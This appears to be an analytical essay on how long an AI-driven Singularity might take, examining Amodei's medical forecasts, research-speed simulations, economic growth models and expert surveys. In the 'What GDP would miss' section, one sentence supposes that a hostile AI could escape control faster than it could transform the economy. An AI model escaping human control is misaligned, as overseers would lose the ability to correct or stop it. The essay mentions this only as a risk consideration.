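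Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major new tool or idea a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Some discoveries also come long after they become possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that with far more talent, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, and many of them can be made in parallel.

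He also lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world moves at its own speed, including cells, animals and laboratory equipment.
- Researchers may lack the data they need, however clever they are.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and their unwillingness to cause harm.
- The laws of physics are fixed.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing cell experiments that replace animal ones. He is still very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. But he thinks a thousand years of progress in five to ten years might be possible, since AI could pursue a vast number of projects in parallel.

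Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge study to separate its benefit from chance and weigh it against side effects. A drug with a large effect is easier to test and approve. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks they could have done it in about two. If a drug took around a year from start to finish, and researchers needed only a few attempts, ten years would be enough for radical change.

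Amodei lists a doubling of human lifespan, to about 150, among the things that might follow. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. This is the weakest part of his case, because the earlier doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths, as he acknowledges, and left the maximum lifespan roughly unchanged. Doubling life expectancy again would require changing ageing itself, and the old trend doesn't show how hard that would be. His other evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. This suggests that longer lives are biologically possible, but not that people could have them within ten years.

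In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty accepts Amodei's vision but thinks he gives too little attention to laboratory work. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, can take a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Scientists can't tell whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. Biologists can't yet simulate a single cell, so Kurzweil's forecast of simulated patients by 2030 looks very ambitious.

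Small practical problems may also be hard to automate. McCarty quotes the scientist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To find the leak, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

Amodei could answer that his AI would direct laboratories and invent new methods, not just analyse data. It could work on McCarty's problems directly, perhaps by replacing *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a bacterium that divides in less than half that time. That would save days on many experiments, but it would not make an Alzheimer's patient decline or recover any faster.

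Other critics find Amodei too cautious. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter complains that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, without explaining why it would stop there. Amodei expects AI to build more powerful AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because extra intelligence helps less and less when something else limits progress.

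By June 2026, clinical evidence did not yet support Amodei's forecasts of curing most cancer or doubling lifespan, according to an assessment Shimabukuro (2026) wrote with ChatGPT's help. Shimabukuro did judge that Amodei was right about biology speeding up. The lack of clinical evidence doesn't refute the forecasts, because Amodei's timeline starts only once very powerful AI exists.

### When every test takes time

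In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated how much intelligence can help if experiments can't go faster. A simulated researcher searches through 100 potentially useful hypotheses mixed with 900 useless ones. It starts with 10 of the useful ones already confirmed, and it can test some hypotheses only after confirming others.

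In this model, a researcher's intelligence is how often it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. An ordinary researcher does so 10 per cent of the time, a superintelligent one 90 per cent, and a perfect one always. Every test takes one unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical version, no matter who runs it. Luuk measured the average time each researcher took to make all the progress it could.

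| Researcher | Digital tests | Physical tests | Physical tests with approval delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 8,753 | 10,093 |
| Superintelligent | 10.5 | 979 | 1,846 |
| Perfect | 9.4 | 902 | 1,732 |

The superintelligent researcher was about nine times as fast as the ordinary one in both versions without approval delays. Making perfect choices added little more speed, because the researcher was already spending nearly all its time on tests it could not skip. These results quantify Max More's 1998 remark that a fast thinker still has to wait for experiments.

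If each physical test were a one-year trial, the ordinary researcher would need about 88 years, the superintelligent one ten and the perfect one nine. Even the perfect researcher would need 45 years with five-year trials, but only nine months with one-month tests. Once a researcher is very good at choosing tests, the total time depends almost entirely on how long each test takes.

The nine-fold gain in the one-year case is close to Amodei's century of progress in a decade, but it does not independently support him, because it follows from Luuk's choice of 10 and 90 per cent. When nearly every hypothesis is useless, random guesses rarely help, so the speed-up approaches the ratio between those two numbers.

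In the version with approval delays, ten of the steps that unlock the most later work take five times as long. This slows the ordinary researcher by 15 per cent, but the superintelligent one takes nearly twice as long. If AI made medical research very efficient, waiting for approval would take up a much larger share of the time.

The simulation probably understates what AI could do. The simulated researcher runs one test at a time, while real laboratories run many at once. Luuk describes the fixed test time as the model's strongest assumption, because a very intelligent researcher might invent an instrument or a substitute test that made all later testing faster. For life extension, the most valuable substitute would be a quick way to measure ageing.

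### Fifty deaths against a hundred

If a treatment greatly reduced deaths among old people, a trial could show it quickly. Suppose 10,000 people aged 70 each have a 2 per cent risk of dying within a year, and half of them receive a treatment that halves the risk. After a year, about 100 of the 5,000 untreated people would have died, compared with about 50 of the treated. That gap is around four times the usual random variation, so chance would be unlikely to explain it.

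With 500 people in each group, the expected result would be ten deaths without the treatment and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the treatment prevented only a tenth of deaths, a one-year trial would need about 160,000 people in each group for an equally clear result. Amodei is therefore right that powerful treatments need much smaller and shorter trials.

Such a trial would not show that the treatment slows ageing, since an excellent heart drug might also save many lives in its first year. The benefit might fade, or a side effect might appear only after ten years of use. Younger people would also be harder to study because fewer of them die. On the pattern in the first table, about 14 of 5,000 people aged 50 would die in a year, and a treatment that halved the risk would reduce this to about seven. But people aged 50 or younger may gain the most from starting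 early, and healthy people need strong evidence of safety before they take a drug for decades.

Showing that people can live to 150 would take far longer, because the 70-year-olds in the trial would need another eighty years to reach that age.

Researchers hope to avoid some of this waiting with biomarkers, measurements that stand in for a slower result. The best-known biomarkers of ageing are epigenetic clocks, which estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA. Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool may be a biomarker of ageing that stays reliable when people are treated. A drug might remove the chemical marks without repairing the body, so that a patient's blood would look younger but she would live no longer.

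A trial of eating less shows how far existing clocks are from that standard. Waziry and colleagues reported in 2023 that two years of reduced calories slowed ageing by 2 to 3 per cent on one clock but made no significant difference on two others. Researchers can't tell from the clocks alone which is right. It would help to compare each clock's readings from old blood samples with how long the donors went on to live. But a clock that predicts natural deaths well might still misjudge a new drug, and only trials with long follow-up can test that.

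Researchers testing treatments for ageing as a whole also have to choose what to measure. The proposed TAME trial of metformin, a diabetes drug, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and count deaths and new cases of several age-related diseases. This is much quicker than waiting to see who reaches 100, but still slow for repeatedly testing and improving a drug, since only two such trials would fit back to back in the early phase of a thirty-year Singularity. The eye trials of partial cellular reprogramming avoid the problem by treating a single condition, but even a clear success would not show how the treatment affects lifespan.

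### Opening stage or late result

Suppose AI as capable as the kind Amodei describes arrived tomorrow. Finding a strong treatment for ageing might take two or three years, including animal tests. Early human trials and a one-year comparison like the one above might take another three. The treatment could then reach many old people by about year seven, if it worked and factories could make enough of it. This schedule is optimistic, but it breaks none of the limits on Amodei's list.

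Escape velocity would take longer to recognise. Someone who was 70 at the start would need death rates to halve by year seven, again by year fourteen and again by year twenty-one. She would then be 91, with the same 2 per cent risk she had at 70. Researchers could develop the later treatments in parallel, but they would have to wait ten years to study how well those treatments worked in people who had taken the earlier ones for ten years. After the first halving, the beginning of escape velocity would look much the same as the effect of an excellent one-off treatment. The difference would be fairly clear by the third halving, about two-thirds of the way through the thirty years.

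Life extension could therefore plausibly come early if it means far fewer deaths from cancer, heart disease and infection, and perhaps a first treatment that slows ageing. Escape velocity would more likely become visible in the second half of the period, and no one would reach 150 within it. People might still change their plans much earlier. A 60-year-old who saw death rates halve once might put off retiring or making a will long before anyone knew whether they would halve again.

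Amodei's essay gives some support to the claimed order. He thinks large medical gains would come within a five-to-ten-year period, and that copying human minds into computers would probably take longer. But machines would already surpass Nobel Prize winners when that period starts, so the order still depends on people directing them towards medicine.

Some of the long trials could start before advanced AIs exist. A six-year trial that starts now will finish sooner than a better one that an AI designs five years from now. Blood samples and death records from today's trials would also give that AI data to learn from as soon as it exists.

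## Abundance: past economic revolutions, weak links and adoption

The thirty-year claim is that the opening stage would bring abundance as well as long life. Industry built by robots could produce a great deal quickly, but ordinary households would notice only once prices and incomes had changed across the whole economy, including the parts where people still have to sell, license, insure and inspect things.

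### What would stop being scarce?

In the strict sense, post-scarcity means that most goods people want cost almost nothing to produce. A modest version would let everybody in the world live about as comfortably as people in rich countries do now. World output is worth roughly $14,000 a year per person, so two doublings would bring it to about $56,000, near the present level in Germany or Britain. At today's growth rate of 3 per cent, that would take 47 years. Doing it in thirty years requires growth of 4.7 per cent, and doing it in twelve, about the length of the claim's early phase, requires 12 per cent. (These figures ignore population growth and assume that people share the output equally, which they have never done.)

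In 1930, John Maynard Keynes imagined something like the modest version, in which his grandchildren's generation would solve the economic problem of scarcity. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes his worry that mankind would then be "deprived of its traditional purpose".

Under the strict version, almost anything a factory can make would be nearly free, but some things, most obviously land, would stay scarce. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who wrote a series of essays on the Singularity, argues in the Foresight Institute's *The heavily-loaded takeoff* that technology good enough for living on Mars is also good enough for living on the ocean. He expects about five times as much livable area by 2100, but none of the new area will be within a ten-minute walk of a particular school in Paris. Suppose everything except housing became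 free, and families that now spend 30 per cent of their income on rent could spend all of it on rent. If nobody built more homes near the school, rents there would roughly triple, and each family would live where it lived before.

Status is scarce by definition, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything. Human attention is limited by the length of the day. A machine might nurse a patient better than any person could, but a patient who wants a person at the bedside still needs some of another person's time.

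Hall also points out that extra output tends to go to less and less valuable uses. He estimates that the text editor he used around 1980 gave him at least a tenth of the value of a much later one, with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation. A thousand-fold rise in output would therefore make a household's life less than a thousand times better, and most of the benefit might come from the first few doublings.

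### Two jumps in the growth rate

Robin Hanson expects the whole economy to speed up abruptly, even if no single AI system outgrows the others. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides economic history into eras of steady exponential growth, separated by short transitions. He uses population as a proxy for output in the earliest era.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings |
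|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold | 10 so far |
| Next era, according to Hanson | A week to a month | 60-fold to 250-fold | |
| Next era, according to Hall | About a year | About 15-fold | |

If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates before and after it, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first visible departure from normal growth. It might then grow a million-fold within another two years, so the whole change would take about five years.

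The range from a week to a month needs a correction, because dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. Hanson may have started from a shorter doubling time. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), his preferred model gives industry an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, which the economy has not yet reached because the shift away from farming is still going on. Dividing 6.3 years by the same numbers gives nine days and just over five weeks.

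Hanson expects machines that can do human work to cause the next jump. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so cheaper labour affects nearly everything, while even a huge advance in farming or mining would affect only a small part of the economy. Factories can also make machine workers much faster than parents can raise and educate children. The price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and a growing economy would spend more on lowering it further. Machines about as capable as people would be enough for all this, without superintelligence, so Hanson's five years could pass without an intelligence explosion.

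Hall finds this "a bit hard to swallow". In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he objects that a series of equal jumps would eventually lead to infinite growth, and proposes that each jump is about a quarter the size of the last. The previous two sped up growth by factors of 250 and 60, so the next would be a factor of about 15, cutting the doubling time from 15 years to one. He also suggests that each revolution starts with a change in how people handle information, and that the physical economy later catches up with the pace of that change. The number of scientific papers doubled about every 15 years from the 1700s, long before the economy did. Computers and the internet have been improving with doubling times of about a year, so perhaps the economy will eventually double yearly too. Hall thinks the shift will take about a decade, as the spread of the internet did, and will probably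 fall in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s.

### How much can two cases show?

Someone who knew only about the jump from hunting to farming could have used Hanson's method to predict the industrial era. Assuming a second 250-fold jump, they would have predicted that the doubling time would fall from 900 years to 3.6. It actually fell to about 15 years, roughly four times the prediction. That is close for a forecast across thousands of years, but with an error of the same size today, a predicted doubling time of a month could turn out to be a week or four months.

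Hall's shrinking series matches the industrial jump exactly only because he chose the rate of shrinkage to fit it, and he has no third jump to test it on. His second argument has a similar weakness, because people can choose among many things that grow at different rates. Hanson notes that the number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. Hall calls part of his own reasoning a shot in the dark.

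The past transitions don't settle how long the next one would last either. According to Hanson, farming took a few thousand years to take over, roughly 1 per cent of the hunting era's doubling time. Industry took a few centuries, about a third of farming's doubling time. Applied to the present doubling time of 15 years, these proportions give about two months and about five years. But relative to the previous era's doubling time, the transition to industry was much more gradual than the transition to farming. If the next were more gradual still, taking twice the present doubling time, it would last thirty years.

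Hanson's forecasts depend heavily on his method. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), dated 1 June, he looked at savings and investment and thought very fast growth might come in about a century and a half. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), he extended the sequence of eras and suggested a transition within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. His later paper fits the same history in two ways, one giving a next doubling time of about 1 to 2 weeks and the other 18 days to four years.

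Hanson checked his models by using only data up to 1900 to predict how much world output would grow by 2000. One predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The model he prefers predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the full arrival of the industrial era forty years too late. These results support the idea that growth within an era is steady, but they don't test his forecast of another jump. In the abstract of another version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998), he writes only that history "weakly suggests" one.

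In a rival account, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), productivity rises by about the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. A rise from 100 to 102 is growth of 2 per cent, but the same two points are only 1 per cent once productivity has reached 200. The yearly amount itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so on this account industry arrived in several modest steps rather than a great jump, and AI might bring another step. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again finds strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods. But all the evidence comes from economies in which people did most of the work, and the pattern may not hold if AI could replace them.

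Hanson's five years would be too fast for the thirty-year claim, because output would grow a million-fold before most medical trials had finished. Hall's timeline fits much better. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, he guesses that AI will begin to put significant pressure on the economy by 2030, and he doesn't expect the "really weird stuff" until after mid-century. The economic shift would then happen during the twenty years or more between useful AI and unfamiliar change.

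### When a tenth of the work stays slow

As with coding in AI research, the slow part of any job limits how fast the whole job gets done. If AI can do 90 hours of a 100-hour job instantly, the other ten hours still take ten hours, so the job goes only ten times faster. To make it a hundred times faster, AI would have to do 99 of the 100 hours instantly.

Those ten hours are the weak link. In an economy, the limit may be tighter or looser than in a single job, because some inputs can partly replace others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, inputs are needed in fixed proportions, as in a recipe where extra flour is useless without more eggs. At one or above, an infinite supply of a single input would be enough to make output infinite.

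Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
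| All office and other mental work (a third) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nine-tenths of all tasks | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Ninety-nine hundredths | 7 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

With σ at a half, automating nine-tenths of the economy gives the same ten-fold limit as the 100-hour job. With σ at 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti think more realistic, the limit is less than three-fold. At that value, infinite productivity in all mental work would make the economy only about a fifth larger. But the formula leaves out an important adjustment. People freed from office work could help with the remaining tasks, which would raise output further.

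### From 2.5 per cent growth to infinity

Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. Machines improve faster than people do. Better machines help to produce more ideas, those ideas improve the machines, and growth speeds up. But the tasks that machines have not yet taken over hold growth back.

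Economic growth depends on how fast machines gain on people. If they continue at the average pace of American business since 1950, about 3.6 per cent a year, growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere gain as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 per cent a year, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

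The second case looks like a thirty-year Singularity. At those growth rates, incomes would quadruple in a little over twenty years, and the explosion would come in the last decade or two. But this case starts with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020, about twice the real American rate, so it didn't match the world even at the start. All its dates would have to be later by however long AI takes to raise growth to that rate.

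The first case also rests on shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the important tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years, a method of measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have gained on people by as little as 0.1 per cent a year instead of 3.6. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have already changed. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical reply, quotes growth of 13 per cent in 2040 for the fast case. It predicts at least 30 per cent by then, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for.

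On the slow path in their model, growth over the next 75 years looks almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3 per cent of them. Growth explodes in the first case and falls back in the second, but only much later, so an observer today couldn't tell which to expect. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously weak links limit growth.

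### A model in which growth comes easily

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives very different results. In this model, computing power trains AI systems and runs "digital workers", which add to people, machinery and natural resources in production. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the economy invests part of the extra output in still more computing power. While automation is under way, growth is 2 to 20 times its usual 3 per cent, and the large gains arrive over roughly a decade.

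Explosive growth doesn't require full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth may exceed 20 per cent when AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, and may exceed 30 per cent when it can do 50 to 70 per cent of them. They then made their model more pessimistic by assuming that workers whose tasks were automated could not move to other tasks, that investors were unsure how far automation would go, and that developers captured only part of the benefit of their research. Growth was still 12 per cent when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks.

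| Model | Assumption | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Machines gain on people as in American business since 1950 | 2.5% in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Machines gain on people as in the computer industry | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Potlogea and Ho, default | Workers move freely and investors foresee the gains | Over 20% with 30% of tasks automated |
| Potlogea and Ho, pessimistic | Workers can't move, investors are unsure, developers capture only part of the benefit | 12% with 40% of tasks automated |

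Much of the gap comes from σ, which is about 0.6 in Potlogea and Ho's default setting, twice Jones and Tonetti's value. By the formula above, infinite productivity in half the economy would almost triple output with the higher value and raise it by about a third with the lower one. Potlogea and Ho say that growth in their model usually still accelerates greatly with much tighter bottlenecks, so σ isn't the whole explanation. Their digital workers can also multiply quickly, and they need no robots to do physical work.

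The default run has already failed as a forecast. It puts investment in AI at $25 trillion in 2025, more than thirty times what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned for all their investment in 2026. It also projects economic growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They can't fully explain the gap in investment. The model may leave out something that investors can see, or investors may be too cautious.

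The model could also be too pessimistic, because it leaves out progress in every technology except AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), notes that models of this kind often predict that growth will plateau after full automation, because they add workers and machines without speeding up invention.

### Twenty years to full automation

Some economists plan for a transition about as long as the thirty-year claim requires. Anton Korinek lists three possibilities in his slides in *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), from JVI, a training institute in Vienna, and considers each more than 10 per cent likely. AI might have an effect like the internet's, advance gradually to AGI over two decades, or reach AGI in three to five years. An article he wrote for the IMF treats the twenty-year path as the baseline.

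*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) provides the model behind these scenarios. It divides human work into tiny tasks of different complexity, and technology gradually automates the more complex ones. Wages depend on how fast automation advances compared with how fast the economy builds machinery and other capital. If automation is slow enough, people always have work that machines can't do, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and machines reach it, wages collapse. They may start to fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds equipment for them to use.

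Once machines can do everything, output can grow as fast as machines can build more machines, as in an industrial explosion. On the twenty-year path, this stage would come only after the two decades of automation, unless growth had already accelerated during that time.

Such growth could still leave many people poorer. Korinek and Suh warn that scarce resources nobody can reproduce, such as land, may make the fall in wages worse. A worker whose wage halved while rents tripled would still face scarcity, even if most goods in the shops were almost free. Hanson thinks even a small part of the new wealth would let everyone live comfortably, but people would need some way to receive it, such as owning shares or land, or getting a government payment.

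Weak links may also delay the benefits of AI longer than its dangers. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that production needs every link to work, but an attacker has to break only one. Machines might have to take over the vast majority of tasks before growth speeds up, while AI that is superhuman at software alone could help someone hack the financial system.

### What firms were doing in 2026

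AI adoption is growing steadily, but most firms do not yet use it. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census survey figures given in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). At that rate, about six percentage points a year, every firm would use AI in about thirteen years. This is only a rough guide, because new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. "Using AI" can also mean anything from one chatbot subscription to a reorganised company.

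Large companies have adopted AI faster, though with little effect on profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) finds that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

Programming is the clearest case of a weak link so far. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity*). If coding were a little over a third of the work of releasing software, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 per cent. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree.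 The download figures suggest that demand was also a limit, because many people didn't want the extra software.

### Why diffusion might take decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a long delay. It separates four stages: the invention of a method, the development of useful products, their adoption, and the slower changes in organisations and laws that make them productive. A laboratory can speed up invention without doing much to speed up the changes in organisations and laws.

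Electricity is the main example. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building around the flow of work, and changed how they hired and trained people. This took decades, partly because existing factories still worked. An insurance company that uses AI in 2026 to write the same letters for the same committees is like a factory that only replaced its steam engine.

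Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that user counts can be misleading. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI spreads even more slowly in medicine, transport and other dangerous settings, because an error can kill someone and developers have to learn from real use in small, careful steps.

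If they are right, the economy could take thirty years to absorb even the AI systems that exist now. Most of the change in daily life would then come from applying AI, regardless of further progress in research. This would support the claim that the change will last thirty years, but it would also make abundance less likely in the first ten or fifteen.

### New firms run by AI workers

Old firms may not need to adapt if new ones replace them. Unlike electric motors, AI workers might start companies. A team of AI systems could design a product, hire contractors, keep the accounts and deal with customers, with no existing habits or departments to reorganise. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expects owners to train a few machine workers intensively and then copy the best. Owners could copy a successful firm's whole staff in the same way, while a human company that doubles in size has to teach its new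 employees how it works.

How long the replacement takes would then depend on how fast the new firms grow. Suppose they begin with a thousandth of the economy and the old firms stay about the same size. If the new firms double their output every year, they catch up in about ten years. Catching up would take five years if they doubled every six months, and thirty if they doubled every three years. Successful young companies often double in a year, though few keep it up for ten years, because they run out of customers, managers or money. AI could supply managers more easily than customers.

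New firms would still face many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A hospital run by AI needs a building, a licence and patients who trust it, and a new law firm must wait for the same judges as an old one. Established companies and professions can also lobby for rules against their new competitors. The reply is therefore strongest for software, design, finance and other work that firms can sell online. In housing, health care and transport, which take up much of an ordinary family's budget, new firms might avoid only some of the delay.

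### What GDP would miss

Economic growth could stay ordinary until after the decisive change. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, though world output had hardly begun to accelerate sharply. AI might similarly shift military or political power years before it builds many factories. A small group could keep the best systems for its own use. A hostile AI would only need to escape control, which might take far less time than doubling the world economy.

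GDP can also hide an improvement in ordinary lives. If the price of a cure falls from $50,000 to $50, spending on it may drop even though many more people can have it. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices and better quality, but they have no good way to count an extra twenty years of healthy life. GDP can also overstate improvement. Output might double several times because companies were building data centres and governments were buying weapons, while most families lived much as before.

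A more useful measure of when abundance reaches households would be what a poor family has to give up for a decent home, food, energy and medical care. Today one could measure that in hours of work. If wages collapsed, the number of hours would become enormous or meaningless, and the better measure would be how many people could count on having those things without a job.

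## Forecasts of the interval, and how far people could stretch it

Another way to estimate how long a Singularity would last is to ask people who work on AI. Researchers have surveyed them since 2012, mostly asking how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The respondents are therefore estimating how fast AI would advance in the laboratory, and we can infer little from their answers about how fast the economy or ordinary lives would change.

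### Two years or thirty

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013. Respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", would exist at some point. They then estimated how likely it was that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median estimates were 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for thirty.

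About 550 people received the questions and 170 replied. The median probability given for an interval of thirty years or less was 90 per cent among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 50 per cent among the most-cited AI researchers. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so the overall figure partly reflects who chose to answer. Some sceptics refused, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers, too few to show whether the refusals had skewed the results. The two said they wanted to gauge opinion and were not offering well-founded predictions.

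Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked much larger groups of machine-learning researchers similar questions, with stricter definitions. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The next step is machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". "Vastly better" can mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a large enough fall in price would count even if the machines became no more capable.

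Another survey question is whether machine intelligence would make technology improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had 738 responses and reports the 2016 medians alongside its own. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 responses, but each person saw only some of the questions, so 282 people answered the question about superintelligence and 298 answered the one about faster technology.

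| Survey | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Tenfold faster technology within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 10% | 75% | | |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 80% |

The two-year figure for superintelligence stayed at 10 per cent, even as researchers brought forward their date for human-level AI from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. They expected the transition to start much sooner but hardly changed their view of how long it would take. This may be a settled judgement, or 10 per cent may simply be what people write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

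Respondents also thought a tenfold speed-up of technology was more likely than superintelligence at both time horizons. Many of them apparently expect, as Hanson does, that large numbers of good but not superintelligent machines would be enough to produce the speed-up.

In a third question, 299 people judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years once AI does nearly all research and development. Of them, 29 per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely.

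### What "within thirty years" means

Someone who gives a 75 per cent chance of superintelligence within thirty years is estimating how likely it is to arrive by then, not how long it will take. A person certain that it would take five years would answer 100 per cent. Müller and Bostrom make the two easy to confuse when they write that AI will move on to superintelligence "in 2 years (10%) to 30 years (75%)".

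Their medians put 65 per cent of the probability between the second year and the thirtieth, but don't show where in that interval it falls. The medians would be the same whether all of it fell in year three or in year twenty-nine.

Estimating a typical length from these numbers requires an assumption about how the probability is spread across possible lengths. One common choice is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where taking twice as long as the median is as likely as taking half as long. If one person held both of Müller and Bostrom's medians, that curve would give a median interval of about 12 years. The AI Impacts figures for 2023 would give about 19 years. In both cases, the chance that the interval lasts between 20 and 40 years is about 15 per cent.

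The same figures leave a substantial chance of a slower change. The probability that superintelligence takes more than thirty years or never comes is 25 per cent in the first survey and 40 per cent in the later one. These intervals also end when superintelligence arrives, while the thirty-year claim runs until people live in ways that people today would not recognise. If superintelligence took 12 years and its effects took another 18 to reach everybody, the whole change would take thirty years, as claimed.

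### Newer answers

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the answers it had collected in December 2024. The researchers surveyed gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098.

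Those two events sound nearly identical, and AI Impacts does not know why the dates are 56 years apart. Sarma and colleagues note that even with a single definition, a question's framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. A difference of that size between two forecasts of the interval may therefore come only from how the questions were framed.

The sample probably also contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. This could affect the survey's forecasts of the interval. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The companies' staff know more about how far automation has gone, and they may also have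 joined because they already expected something dramatic.

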